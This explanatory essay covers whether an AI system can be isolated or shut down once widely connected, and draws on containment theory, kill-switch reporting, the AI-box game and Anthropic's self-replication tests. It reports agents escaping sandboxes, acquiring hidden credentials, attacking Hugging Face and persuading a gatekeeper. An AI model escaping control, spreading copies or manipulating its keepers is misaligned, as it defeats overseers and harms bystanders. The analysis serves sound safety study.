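# Isolating an AI system from communication networks: why it fails after wide connection, and what exclusion would cost

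## What isolation means and what the argument claims

Isolating an AI system means letting it interact only with the people and machines its keepers have chosen. Writers on AI safety also call this boxing or containment. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, describe it as an attempt to stop a powerful AI from interacting with the world at large, except for limited communication with a human contact. They list two difficulties: the keepers may not be able to block every interaction, and the AI may talk someone into letting it out. Much of this discussion dates from years when powerful AI was hypothetical. Companies now sell AI systems that work over the internet all day, so the practical question is now what anyone could do about such a system once it is connected.

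Suppose an ordinary commercial AI system answers questions from millions of people, sends messages on behalf of some of them, and runs code on machines that belong to other companies. Its developer finds evidence that it is doing things nobody asked for, and someone proposes cutting it off. That could mean that the developer stops it from answering, a network operator blocks its traffic, or the owners of the machines where it runs code turn those machines off. Each step stops a different part of the activity and takes something away from different people.

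According to one argument about such cases, people can isolate a capable AI only before they connect it widely, and excluding it afterwards would also cut off many people who use the same networks or depend on the AI.

### The terms

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and other networks. Some contact usually remains, since people still carry updates in and results out on storage media. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a paper on containing systems whose connections change, expresses the difference as two counts, |A| and |R|, where A is the set of links that are live when an inspector looks and R is the set of distinct channels by which media ever cross. An inspector who confirms that the machine is unplugged has correctly found that |A| is zero. But the defender has to block every channel in R, and |R| is above zero at any facility that ever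 imports a file. An inspection before the medium arrives, or after the machine has read it, takes as much effort as a well-timed one and contains nothing. Because defenders carry the media across an air gap themselves, they have the advantage of setting the timetable.

A sandbox is a computing environment in which software runs with limited access to anything outside. It is usually a weaker barrier than an air gap because a physical connection may exist, and only software rules keep the AI from using it. Those rules can fail. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* mentions one such failure in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped to the open internet.

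A channel is any route by which information or influence leaves a system, including its answers to people. The argument depends on this broad definition. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* defends it on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book warning against building superhuman AI. They imagine an AI that may speak to only one person, Alice, who uses its advice to build new technology. Alice will have to take many steps that she does not fully understand, and through her the AI acts on the world. An AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete has no such channel, but it is also useless. Their point holds, although channels differ enormously in how much information they carry. A system that may answer only yes or no passes a single bit per question, while one with an open internet connection may be able to send out a copy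 of itself.

Such a copy consists of the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model and, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, influences how it performs. To run the model elsewhere, someone, or the AI itself, must copy this file to another machine with enough computing power. Finding such a machine is an obstacle, but a smaller one than the size of the largest data centres suggests. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

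An agent is an AI model set up to take actions with tools over many steps, such as searching files, calling other programs and sending messages. Agents complicate a cut-off because they can have their own access. Colgan and colleagues report that agents in tests have already acquired and used accounts and credentials that their operators did not know about. An operator who revokes every known credential may therefore still miss some.

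Quarantine means cutting off an AI, or the machines and accounts it uses, after someone has connected it, whereas isolation comes before any connection. The argument is that quarantine is a poor substitute for isolation.

### Isolated, hosted and dispersed systems

How poor a substitute depends on where the AI runs and who controls the machines.

An isolated system has no route to outside networks except channels its keepers control. The keepers can close those channels or turn off the hardware without anyone else's cooperation. OpenAI's training runs are a recent example, or close to one. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the company paused training of its most powerful models after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed the training on 1 October 2026 with the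 models disconnected from the internet.

A hosted system communicates widely but runs only on machines that its developer or known providers control. The leading chatbots are hosted systems. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that the most powerful AIs people reach through a phone run in corporate data centres, so turning off the phone does nothing to them. The company that runs the servers is much better placed to cut the system off. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable."

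In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required their developer, Anthropic, to deny access to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, dates both the order's arrival and the loss of access for all customers to 12 June. Access returned on 1 July. The episode is good evidence that a host can withdraw a model from all its customers within a day. It is weaker evidence about whether a host could do so in an emergency, since Anthropic was obeying a legal order and had no AI working against it.

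Hosts can also stop work that customers never see. OpenAI says its new control system can halt a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to do so (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). By contrast, a run in September went on for about two and a half hours before staff shut it down by hand, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

The word "switch" simplifies matters. The Indian Express's *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) notes that an AI system may run in many data centres around the world, with backup systems that keep it running during an outage. Colgan and colleagues also list several parties that hold a switch of some kind: the developer can shut down the model, the data-centre operator can close the facility, network companies can cut its connections, and a utility can cut its power.

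In an invented case in their report, a firm licenses a model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The original developer has no operational control over the resulting agent, so it cannot shut the agent down. The system is still hosted, because a known operator controls the machines, but anyone who wants to stop it must go to that operator.

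A dispersed system has copies running on machines that its developer does not control. Harmless examples are common because some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison blogged about running one such model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop (Willison, 2026). *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, observes that open models quickly turn up on file-sharing networks and cloud drives after release, so turning off one server would not erase them. Willison can shut down the copy on his laptop, but the developer cannot, and nobody can shut down all the copies at once.

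The worrying case is a rogue AI (an AI system acting outside the control of its developers and users) that has spread in the same way. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a range of cases, from an AI that has reached only a few data centres, which authorities can easily find and shut off, to one with many copies running on consumer hardware or on a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Dispersal is therefore a matter of degree, and ten copies in two known buildings are much closer to the hosted condition than ten thousand copies on home computers.

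### The argument step by step

With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. To isolate an AI, its keepers must control every channel it has.
2. Wide connection multiplies those channels, and it may also let copies of the weights reach machines that the developer does not control.
3. Once an AI is dispersed, defenders have two ways to exclude it. They can tell it apart from other users and block only the traffic, accounts or machines they think belong to it (selective exclusion), or they can cut off a whole network or region (general shutdown).
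4. Both ways cut off people as well as the AI.
5. Therefore isolation must come early, or exclusion will be very costly.

The word "may" matters in the second premise because a hosted system can talk to millions of people for years while its weights stay where they are. More channels make it harder to watch what leaves, and *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI products with access to email, photos and calendars already produce far too many interactions for people to monitor effectively. This loss of oversight becomes dispersal only if somebody steals or releases the weights, or if the AI copies them out itself. Otherwise, the third premise does not apply.

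Stopping an AI does not always stop what it has set in motion. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that an off switch is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. They say it works when people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. But other people and systems may already have acted on what the AI produced. In the commercial case above, the developer could stop the model in minutes and still leave behind the messages it had sent and any code it had started on other companies' machines.

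The fourth premise is certain for a general shutdown, which cuts people off by design. For selective exclusion, it depends on how often defenders wrongly block a person or legitimate service as if it were the AI. Each of these false positives adds to the harm, and a good enough method of distinguishing the AI from legitimate users would make that harm small. Selective exclusion also includes finding the AI's hardware, so the premise does not assume that defenders must identify the AI from its traffic alone.

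The conclusion is also weaker than the slogan that isolation is possible "only before" wide connection. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". He treats these as different problems because a costly recovery needs a response plan, while a loss of control that can't be reversed has to be prevented. The five steps support only the claim that recovery would be costly. Showing that it would be impossible requires separate evidence that copies could survive even a general shutdown and start again when it ended. Gruetzemacher warns of this possibility, describing dormant copies on scattered devices.

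### Two groups of people who lose access

Talk of "cutting people off" runs together two kinds of loss.

Some people lose access because they share a network or machines with the AI, even if they have never used it. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an employee of the software company ThoughtSpot, describes this problem inside a large organisation, where thousands of models, agents and outside services are connected. Shutting all of it down to stop one misbehaving agent would also halt everything else on the same infrastructure. ThoughtSpot sells software to such organisations, but the point about shared infrastructure does not depend on that.

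Other people lose access because they use the AI. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and urges organisations to plan for one. Dependence can also weaken control before an emergency. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical means to turn an AI off, yet hesitate because it has no workable alternative.

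People who merely share a network with the AI need a different remedy from people who use it. Better methods of telling the AI apart from people would protect the first group, but users would still lose the service even if the cut-off affected only the AI. Users need a substitute, such as another model or staff who can still do the work by hand. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off users without disrupting the internet, but it faced the same kind of problem that the third premise describes. It could not separate the people covered by the order from everyone else, so everyone lost access.

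The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on which of the three conditions a system is in. Cutting off an isolated system does outsiders little harm, because few of them rely on it yet. A hosted system has a host who can switch it off, which would mainly harm its users; people who only share the internet with it need not lose anything. The danger is that the host may act too late, after the system's weights have been copied elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, addresses hosted systems. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, IT Brew reports, but that ability would not reach copies on other people's machines. The whole argument applies only to a dispersed system, where both users and non-users stand to lose.

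Writers on the subject take three main views. Some hold that isolation cannot last once an AI has a connection, some that isolation works if it begins before the AI is connected, and others that people can still cut a connected AI off from the machines it runs on. They disagree about whether isolation has held in practice, how fast an AI could spread, whether defenders could tell it apart from people, how much harm a cut-off would cause, and whether anyone would order one in time.

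## The view that isolation cannot last once an AI is connected

In an older version of this view, an AI runs on one machine in a locked room, and its keepers cannot use it without giving it some influence on the world. In a newer version, copies of a model spread through cheap household devices until nobody can shut them all down. Evidence for one version does little to support the other.

### Safe but useless

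Much of the discussion draws on *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI that far exceeds the best human minds. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises his catalogue of control methods. Some try to give the AI goals that suit people. Others limit what it can do by boxing it, running it on inferior hardware, making it depend on rewards from humans, or setting tripwires that shut it down when it becomes too dangerous.

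Bostrom sees the same trade-off between safety and usefulness that Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with their AI buried in concrete. He argues that if the keepers allow even a minimal channel, they can no longer fully guarantee safety. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested in 2012 that keepers could narrow the channel by letting the AI answer only yes or no.

A model with nine billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), compressed to four bits each, takes up 36 billion bits. If it could give only one yes-or-no answer a second, it would need more than 1,100 years to send out a copy of itself. But twenty answers are enough to pick one option out of a million, such as one design from a long list of candidates. So a very narrow channel gives excellent protection against an AI that copies itself out, but much less against one that steers the people who act on its answers.

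Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on that steering, using the earlier example of Alice, who builds new technology on an AI's advice. To confirm that an invention does what its makers want and nothing else, someone would have to understand it. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to inspecting a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to deceive the inspectors. The comparison fits a new drug or an industrial process fairly well, since harmful effects may appear only after years of use. It is too strong for some other kinds of work, such as formal mathematical proofs, which a simple program can check line by line no matter who or what wrote them. How much a box protects therefore depends on what its keepers want from the AI, and a developer that limited itself to checkable results would give up much of the technology's value.

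Developers have mostly not tried to isolate their AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that fifteen years ago, sceptics told them nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action. They now regard the idea of boxing an AI as quaint. Companies train their models on cloud computers connected to the internet, even when the model has no internet access during training, and they let models run code. If Anyone Builds It also cites a 2024 paper that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models, 19 of which allowed someone to run code remotely. These are mainly openings for human attackers, and an AI would still have to find and use them, but they make it hard to believe that the software around a commercial model reliably contains it.

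Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the developers' behaviour to competition. They argue that an AI that can read email and browse the web earns more money, and that a company that constrained its AI tightly would lose ground to a more reckless one. These incentives can change. OpenAI's decision to resume training in October 2026 with its models disconnected came after an embarrassing failure, but it shows that a leading developer will accept some isolation when the alternative looks worse. However, the isolation applied only to training. OpenAI's customers still use connected models, and a company that sells answers over the internet cannot disconnect that part of its business.

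### Persuading the guard

Any channel that reaches a person gives the AI someone to persuade. Yudkowsky tested this in a role-playing game over private chat, in which he played the AI and another person played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper would pay $20 if Yudkowsky talked his way out, and Yudkowsky would pay nothing if he failed. Yudkowsky won, and he says he did not cheat by, for example, offering the gatekeeper $21 to give in. Alfonseca and colleagues cite his experiment as a sign that an AI that only answers questions could still use social engineering, or manipulating people to get past security.

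The game is a counterexample to the belief that a person can always keep an AI confined simply by deciding to, because a human with no superhuman abilities used a chat window to persuade the gatekeeper to release him. But a single win is not enough to estimate how often such persuasion would succeed. The gatekeeper stood to lose $20, whereas a real guard might be risking a career or something far worse. Yudkowsky's account also omits what he said, so readers cannot judge whether his argument would work on a guard who expected it.

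The set-up also gave one person the power to open the box. A laboratory could instead require several people to agree, or give the person who talks to the AI no power to release it. In the second case, the AI would have to persuade someone it never speaks to, or get its contact to persuade them. These arrangements would make manipulation harder but not impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently smart AI probably could manipulate even a very suspicious gatekeeper, but they complain that readers often mistake this for their main point. A gatekeeper can keep the AI confined and still build something harmful, so better gatekeepers do not help.

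### Why no test can clear every program

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people could contain a superintelligent AI perfectly and let experts examine it inside, and ask whether the experts could then establish that it was safe to release. Yampolskiy's answer was that nobody should release such an AI under any circumstances. Alfonseca and colleagues try to prove mathematically that no general method could determine whether it was safe.

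Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can solve it for every program and every input. The usual argument starts by assuming that some checker always gives the right answer. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stopping if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

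Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would give us exactly this impossible checker. Mathematicians call such an argument a reduction.

1. Assume that there is a procedure Harm(R, D) that always finishes, and that answers "true" if running program R on input D would harm people and "false" if it would not.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I). It first runs T on I, with no access to the outside world. If T stops, it then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time to do so.
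3. T cannot hurt anyone while it runs, because it has no access to the outside world. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and is harmless if T runs for ever.
4. Now apply the test to the new program. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T stops on I.
5. The test for harm has therefore solved the halting problem for T and I. Since T and I could be any program and any input, and no procedure solves the halting problem for all of them, Harm cannot exist.

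Suppose, for example, that T searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stops when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so T stops and HaltHarm runs its harmful routine if and only if the conjecture is false. A perfect test for harm would therefore have to settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other question that someone can write as a search.

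To argue that the impossibility extends from arbitrary programs to superintelligent ones, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any other program, that its input (the state of the world) could be arbitrarily complex, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. They add that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Under Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, no general procedure can decide whether a program's behavior has a given property if some programs have that property and others lack it. Displaying superintelligence would be such a property.

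### What the proof leaves possible

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a test that gives the right answer for every program, whereas people who want to contain an AI need an answer for only one. Although the halting problem is undecidable, people can still prove that particular programs stop. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that in practice people can make the error rate arbitrarily small but never zero. They also point out that billions of programs already run on connected machines with no formal guarantee of safety, and that people still use their phones every day. They consider it unclear whether the same practical confidence could extend to a superintelligence.

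People could also prevent the harm by refusing to run the program. Someone who reads HaltHarm and sees a call to HarmHumans() at the end can decline to run it without knowing anything about Goldbach's conjecture. The paper's definition of containment excludes this solution, because it requires a control strategy to stop the AI when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. A keeper who refuses to run any program he does not fully understand would prevent the harm but fail to meet the definition, because he would also block harmless programs. This is a serious drawback, and it is the same trade-off between safety and usefulness that Bostrom described, but it is no reason to think that the AI would get out.

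Time limits help less than they seem to. A computer can always find out whether a program stops within, say, a billion steps by running it for that many steps. So the halting problem is no obstacle to a keeper who runs an AI for an hour at a time and asks only about that hour. But predicting whether the AI's output will harm people also means predicting what people will do with it, possibly years later, and nobody can simulate the world in that much detail. This practical difficulty supports Alfonseca and colleagues' case more strongly than their theorem alone does.

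Engineers can prove that some programs behave correctly if they restrict the programs and inputs severely enough, and they use such proofs in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. The paper rejects this approach for superintelligence because a machine that is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. An advocate of boxing could reasonably reply that the keepers do not need to prove anything about the AI if they can prove something about the box. A device that passes on one bit and discards everything else is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly without knowing what is behind it, and keepers can unplug a cable without predicting what the AI will do.

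The theorem also does not depend on whether an AI is connected. It applies equally to an AI in a sealed room, an AI with millions of users and a calendar app, so it cannot explain why isolation would fail after wide connection in particular. It is relevant instead to the decision to connect, because it rules out a general procedure that certifies any AI as harmless before release, so developers must decide on weaker evidence.

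Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* makes a broader case on the same foundation. It defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI will do and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation, and it gives five reasons why nobody can have such control. One comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. If an AI acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, then before building a more powerful successor it must prove that the successor's own proofs are trustworthy, and Löb's theorem rules out that kind of proof in general. This is a real difficulty for AI systems that improve themselves. Another argument is much weaker. An AI that receives the order "disobey this order" can neither obey nor disobey it, and Haider takes this as a sign that explicit control is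 flawed. The example shows only that nobody can carry out a contradictory order, and a box does not depend on the AI obeying orders.

Her discussion of shutdown is more relevant to connected systems. She describes work by Soares and colleagues from 2015 on designing an AI that is indifferent to whether people switch it off. Such an AI has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to put even trivial effort into keeping the switch working. If it builds other programs, it may leave them without an off switch because including one would take effort. The keepers could still turn off the hardware in a sealed room, but on the open internet those programs could run on machines the keepers cannot reach.

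Haider still recommends monitoring, human oversight and formal checks, which reduce the risk without removing it. Her position is close to that of people who design safeguards, who never expected perfection. Neither she nor Alfonseca and colleagues discuss what happens to other people when somebody cuts off an AI that is already in use. The loss they have in mind is the benefit that humanity forgoes by isolating an AI early and keeping it locked away.

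### The botnet warnings

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much more specific version of the view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay dated 12 September 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, 2026). He argues that developers should slow the pace at which they improve their models, partly because of an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He writes that a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

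The forecast assumes that abilities keep growing at the recent accelerating rate and that the agents remain as badly behaved as those in July, and Amodei says only that the takeover "could" happen. He proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. These measures are meant to take effect before such a swarm exists, and he says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. Amodei shares the fear that a connected AI could escape anyone's control, but thinks there is still time to prevent it.

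He also doesn't say where the swarm would run. If it remained a hosted system and only directed hijacked machines elsewhere, those machines would lose that direction as soon as the developer shut it down. The botnet would persist only if other machines could carry on alone, which would require the models to move to them.

A research post by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team on 12 October addressed sceptics' objections that models are too big to move efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power outside a data centre. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes the post's central warning that a self-replicating AI would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off". An ordinary botnet usually takes its orders from a small number of servers, which investigators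 can seize. Seizing a server achieves much less if every part of the network can make its own decisions.

Anthropic supported the warning with tests on small models that anyone can download. It ran one across 15 cheap Android television boxes, none of which had enough memory to hold the whole model. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the tasks that self-copying requires but could not reliably complete the whole process. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, did complete it, though under easy conditions. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026), a Czech news article, calls this the weakest point of the demonstration, because the devices were emulated and left open to access. The article adds that Anthropic admits it has not publicly shown a model spreading among real consumer devices in normal use. The tests also did not show a model copying itself through commercial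 data centres, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

Extrapolating from the historical rate of improvement, Anthropic forecasts that small models will have the necessary ability by the end of 2026 if that rate continues. These models had not yet managed the task even in the laboratory, and success there would still fall short of success against devices that their owners had secured.

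The researchers admit they know little about what form this would take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them on three possibilities: a slow "digital slime mold" on poorly secured devices, a powerful model that breaks into data centres quickly, or one that swindles people out of computing credits. They recommend securing devices and preparing for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay". That phrase comes closer than anything in Amodei's essay to the claim that people could not undo the connection.

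The slime-mould version would have limited intelligence. Volný reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet as large as Kimwolf, an existing botnet of hijacked devices, could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined computing power of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. AI companies buy these chips by the thousand. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news article, puts Kimwolf at more than two million devices, which works out to about 15 for each copy. A copy divided among 15 devices has a weakness that a copy on a single machine lacks, because it stops if enough of those devices lose power or their connection, unless it has spares to take over.

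Nobody had to break GLM-5.2 or the other tested models out of isolation, because their developers had already published the weights. A criminal could start such a botnet deliberately. The claim that isolation cannot last is irrelevant to open models like these, since their isolation ended on the day of release. If the weights were private, such a botnet would still require a theft or an escape first.

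The botnet would also run on other people's property. Anthropic mentions smart ovens, refrigerators and robot vacuum cleaners as possible future hosts, and the owners would not know that their appliances were running part of an AI. An internet provider that disconnected an infected household would cut off the family along with the device. This harm to bystanders follows from the botnet scenario but not from the proof or the story of Alice.

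### Experts who call the warning exaggerated

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the sharpest response. He told Reuters that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", and he described the post as an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, and the models it tested came from developers that give their weights away. Cybernews notes that the post has intensified the debate between the two approaches. Anthropic could still be right despite its interest, and Martin objected more to inferring a crisis from the experiments than to the experiments themselves.

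Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, raised more technical objections in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* He expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts that they will take the form or have the consequences that Anthropic describes. He thinks each device in the test network was trivial to break into, and that "self-replicating" is a misleading label for a model split across several machines, because it does not behave like a worm or a virus.

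Bailey also questions the novelty of what Anthropic demonstrated. He co-wrote a well-known study of Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that in 2016 knocked Amazon, GitHub, PayPal and other services offline for many users in the United States and Europe. Mirai already worked on many kinds of device, although people had to adapt the software for each new type of processor. An AI might do that work. Bailey accepts that this would be new but does not think Anthropic demonstrated it convincingly. He expects AI to change the economics between attackers and defenders, but not to enable new kinds of attack. His example is still a reason not to be complacent, because Mirai caused that disruption without AI.

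Other specialists took the warning more seriously. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have started to worry in the summer of 2027, a difference of only months from Anthropic. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was troubled by the idea of a worm that improvises ways to take over devices. If it needs no central service, he said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), "there may be no single place to shut it down". Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider the possibility after the summer's incidents, but warned against treating it as a prediction because nobody knows how likely it is.

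Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes an earlier report from the UK's AI Security Institute. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but the institute judged that models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

Martin, Bailey and Ji dispute the evidence, the novelty and the likelihood of the threat, but their quoted criticisms do not address the claim that a botnet of independent copies would have no central switch. Anthropic is probably right about that, almost by definition, but it proves less than the headlines suggest. Defenders have dealt with widely scattered infections before, one network at a time. *Anthropic предупреждает* mentions internet providers that isolated infected networks and cleared 92% of Mirai in 14 days, and notes that the United Kingdom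 has since banned the default passwords that make such devices easy to hijack. Anthropic's researchers expect that AI botnets could adapt to such measures. Mirai could not rewrite its own methods while the providers were removing it, so its removal is encouraging but weak evidence that the same measures would work against a botnet that can learn.

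## The view that isolation works if it comes before connection

Many security specialists blame the escapes of 2026 on poor engineering. They think developers put capable AI systems into badly built sandboxes and failed to monitor them, so the escapes are weak evidence of how well a good container would work. Some writers on AI containment go further and argue that people can contain a capable AI if they build the container first and keep the system disconnected until they know what it can do.

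### Lax sandboxes

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the security of the sandboxes used for OpenAI's runaway agents was "extremely lax" in Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story. He thinks no security engineer would have let the system run. He doesn't see the agents' behaviour as rebellious, because they were rewarded for communicating with each other. In the same story, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne called the attack on Hugging Face an example of negligence, although he sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believes that even a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have made a similar escape.

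If Ptacek is right, the escape is poor evidence about whether the newest models can defeat good security, because these agents never faced any. The standard equipment also seems too weak. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, cannot contain a modern agent that is skilled at hacking.

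James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, thinks researchers should make sandboxes stronger. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he said his group published a paper in 2025 on new hardware and software to make escapes harder, when some people still dismissed the danger as science fiction. He also notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the companies' accounts of what happened. Critics of the sandboxes have the same problem, since most of them rely on published reports.

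*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) criticises OpenAI's staff as well as its software. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, recounts that an internal team saw an agent posting to an improvised message board in late May and did nothing. Staff acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed a component, and they rebuilt the environment without repairing a flaw that had been public for weeks. Better sandbox software would not have prevented that delay, because the team had already noticed the problem. Containment also requires people with the duty and authority to act on what they see.

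### What a container has to do

The argument for building the container early predates these incidents. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) starts from the fact that nobody knows what motives or abilities a future AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) will have. Careful developers will therefore test it before they use it. But the test itself may be dangerous, because some goals would give the AI a reason to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet, or talk its operators into doing something harmful.

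Because of those three dangers, the container must keep the AI from altering the equipment that measures it, or the results will be worthless. It must also block every route by which the weights could leave and limit what the AI can achieve by persuading the staff. The keepers have not yet measured the AI's abilities, so they cannot build the container just strong enough for the AI they expect.

In a 2017 follow-up paper, Babcock and colleagues listed seven subproblems, which Turchin (2021) quotes in *Catching Treacherous Turn*. Keepers must identify the threats they face, balance security against usability, choose concrete mechanisms, manage sensitive information and allow for human weaknesses. They also need tripwires that reveal misbehaviour, and "graceful degradation", meaning that the failure of one part should not bring down the rest.

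None of these writers promises perfect containment. The 2016 paper identifies weaknesses in the available mechanisms. By Turchin's account, the follow-up distinguishes heavy containment, which would work for a superintelligence, from light containment, which works only for limited AI. It predicts that sensible researchers with limited resources will settle for something in between, which would still be expensive and would have some chance of stopping an advanced AI.

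### How the parts fit together

Physical separation comes first because it does not depend on software working correctly. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scheme from March 2026 that scores each barrier from 0 to 4. A barrier scores 1 if the confined program can ignore it, 2 if the program cannot bypass it from inside but an operator could reconfigure it, and 3 if the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly. Only structural barriers score 4. The chief executive thinks a properly configured sandbox would have changed the course of the OpenAI incident. His company is a vendor, but the scale is useful because "sandboxed" can otherwise describe anything from an instruction the program can ignore to the absence of a network cable.

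An isolated system still needs material to work on. Its keepers can supply documents through a device that physically passes data in only one direction. To get answers, they need a second channel leading out. This channel should be as narrow as the work allows, like Yampolskiy's yes-or-no channel, and a fixed format lets people check what passes through it.

Human review works only if there is little to review. A person who spends two minutes on each output can check 240 in an eight-hour day, which is enough for a small research project but far too few for a public chatbot. Repetition causes problems long before that limit. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's security testers, warns that people who must keep approving an agent's actions may get used to it and approve risky ones without looking. A reviewer who approves everything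 adds no protection, even though the process still formally includes a human check.

Since any of these measures can fail, designers use several. Turchin borrows his arrangement from nuclear power stations, where the main aim is to keep the chain reaction at a safe, steady level, and the concrete shell around the reactor is a weaker defence in case that fails. He collects more than 50 ideas into four levels:

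1. The AI's own design makes it fail safely.
2. The keepers limit its abilities, prevent it from improving itself, and install circuit breakers that stop it if it turns against them.
3. Barriers isolate it from the outside world.
4. If it escapes, people try to stop it from a distance.

Isolation is only the third level of defence. Turchin puts most weight on the second, preventing self-improvement, because he thinks an AI that cannot improve itself cannot become clever enough to break the other defences. Confinement also makes secret self-improvement harder, because the AI would have to use methods that it could invent without already being superintelligent and that its keepers would not notice. Building a model of itself, for example, would more than double its use of computing power, which the keepers could measure.

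### Independent layers and shared causes

Suppose three layers protect a system, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, which is one hundredth the failure rate of any single layer.

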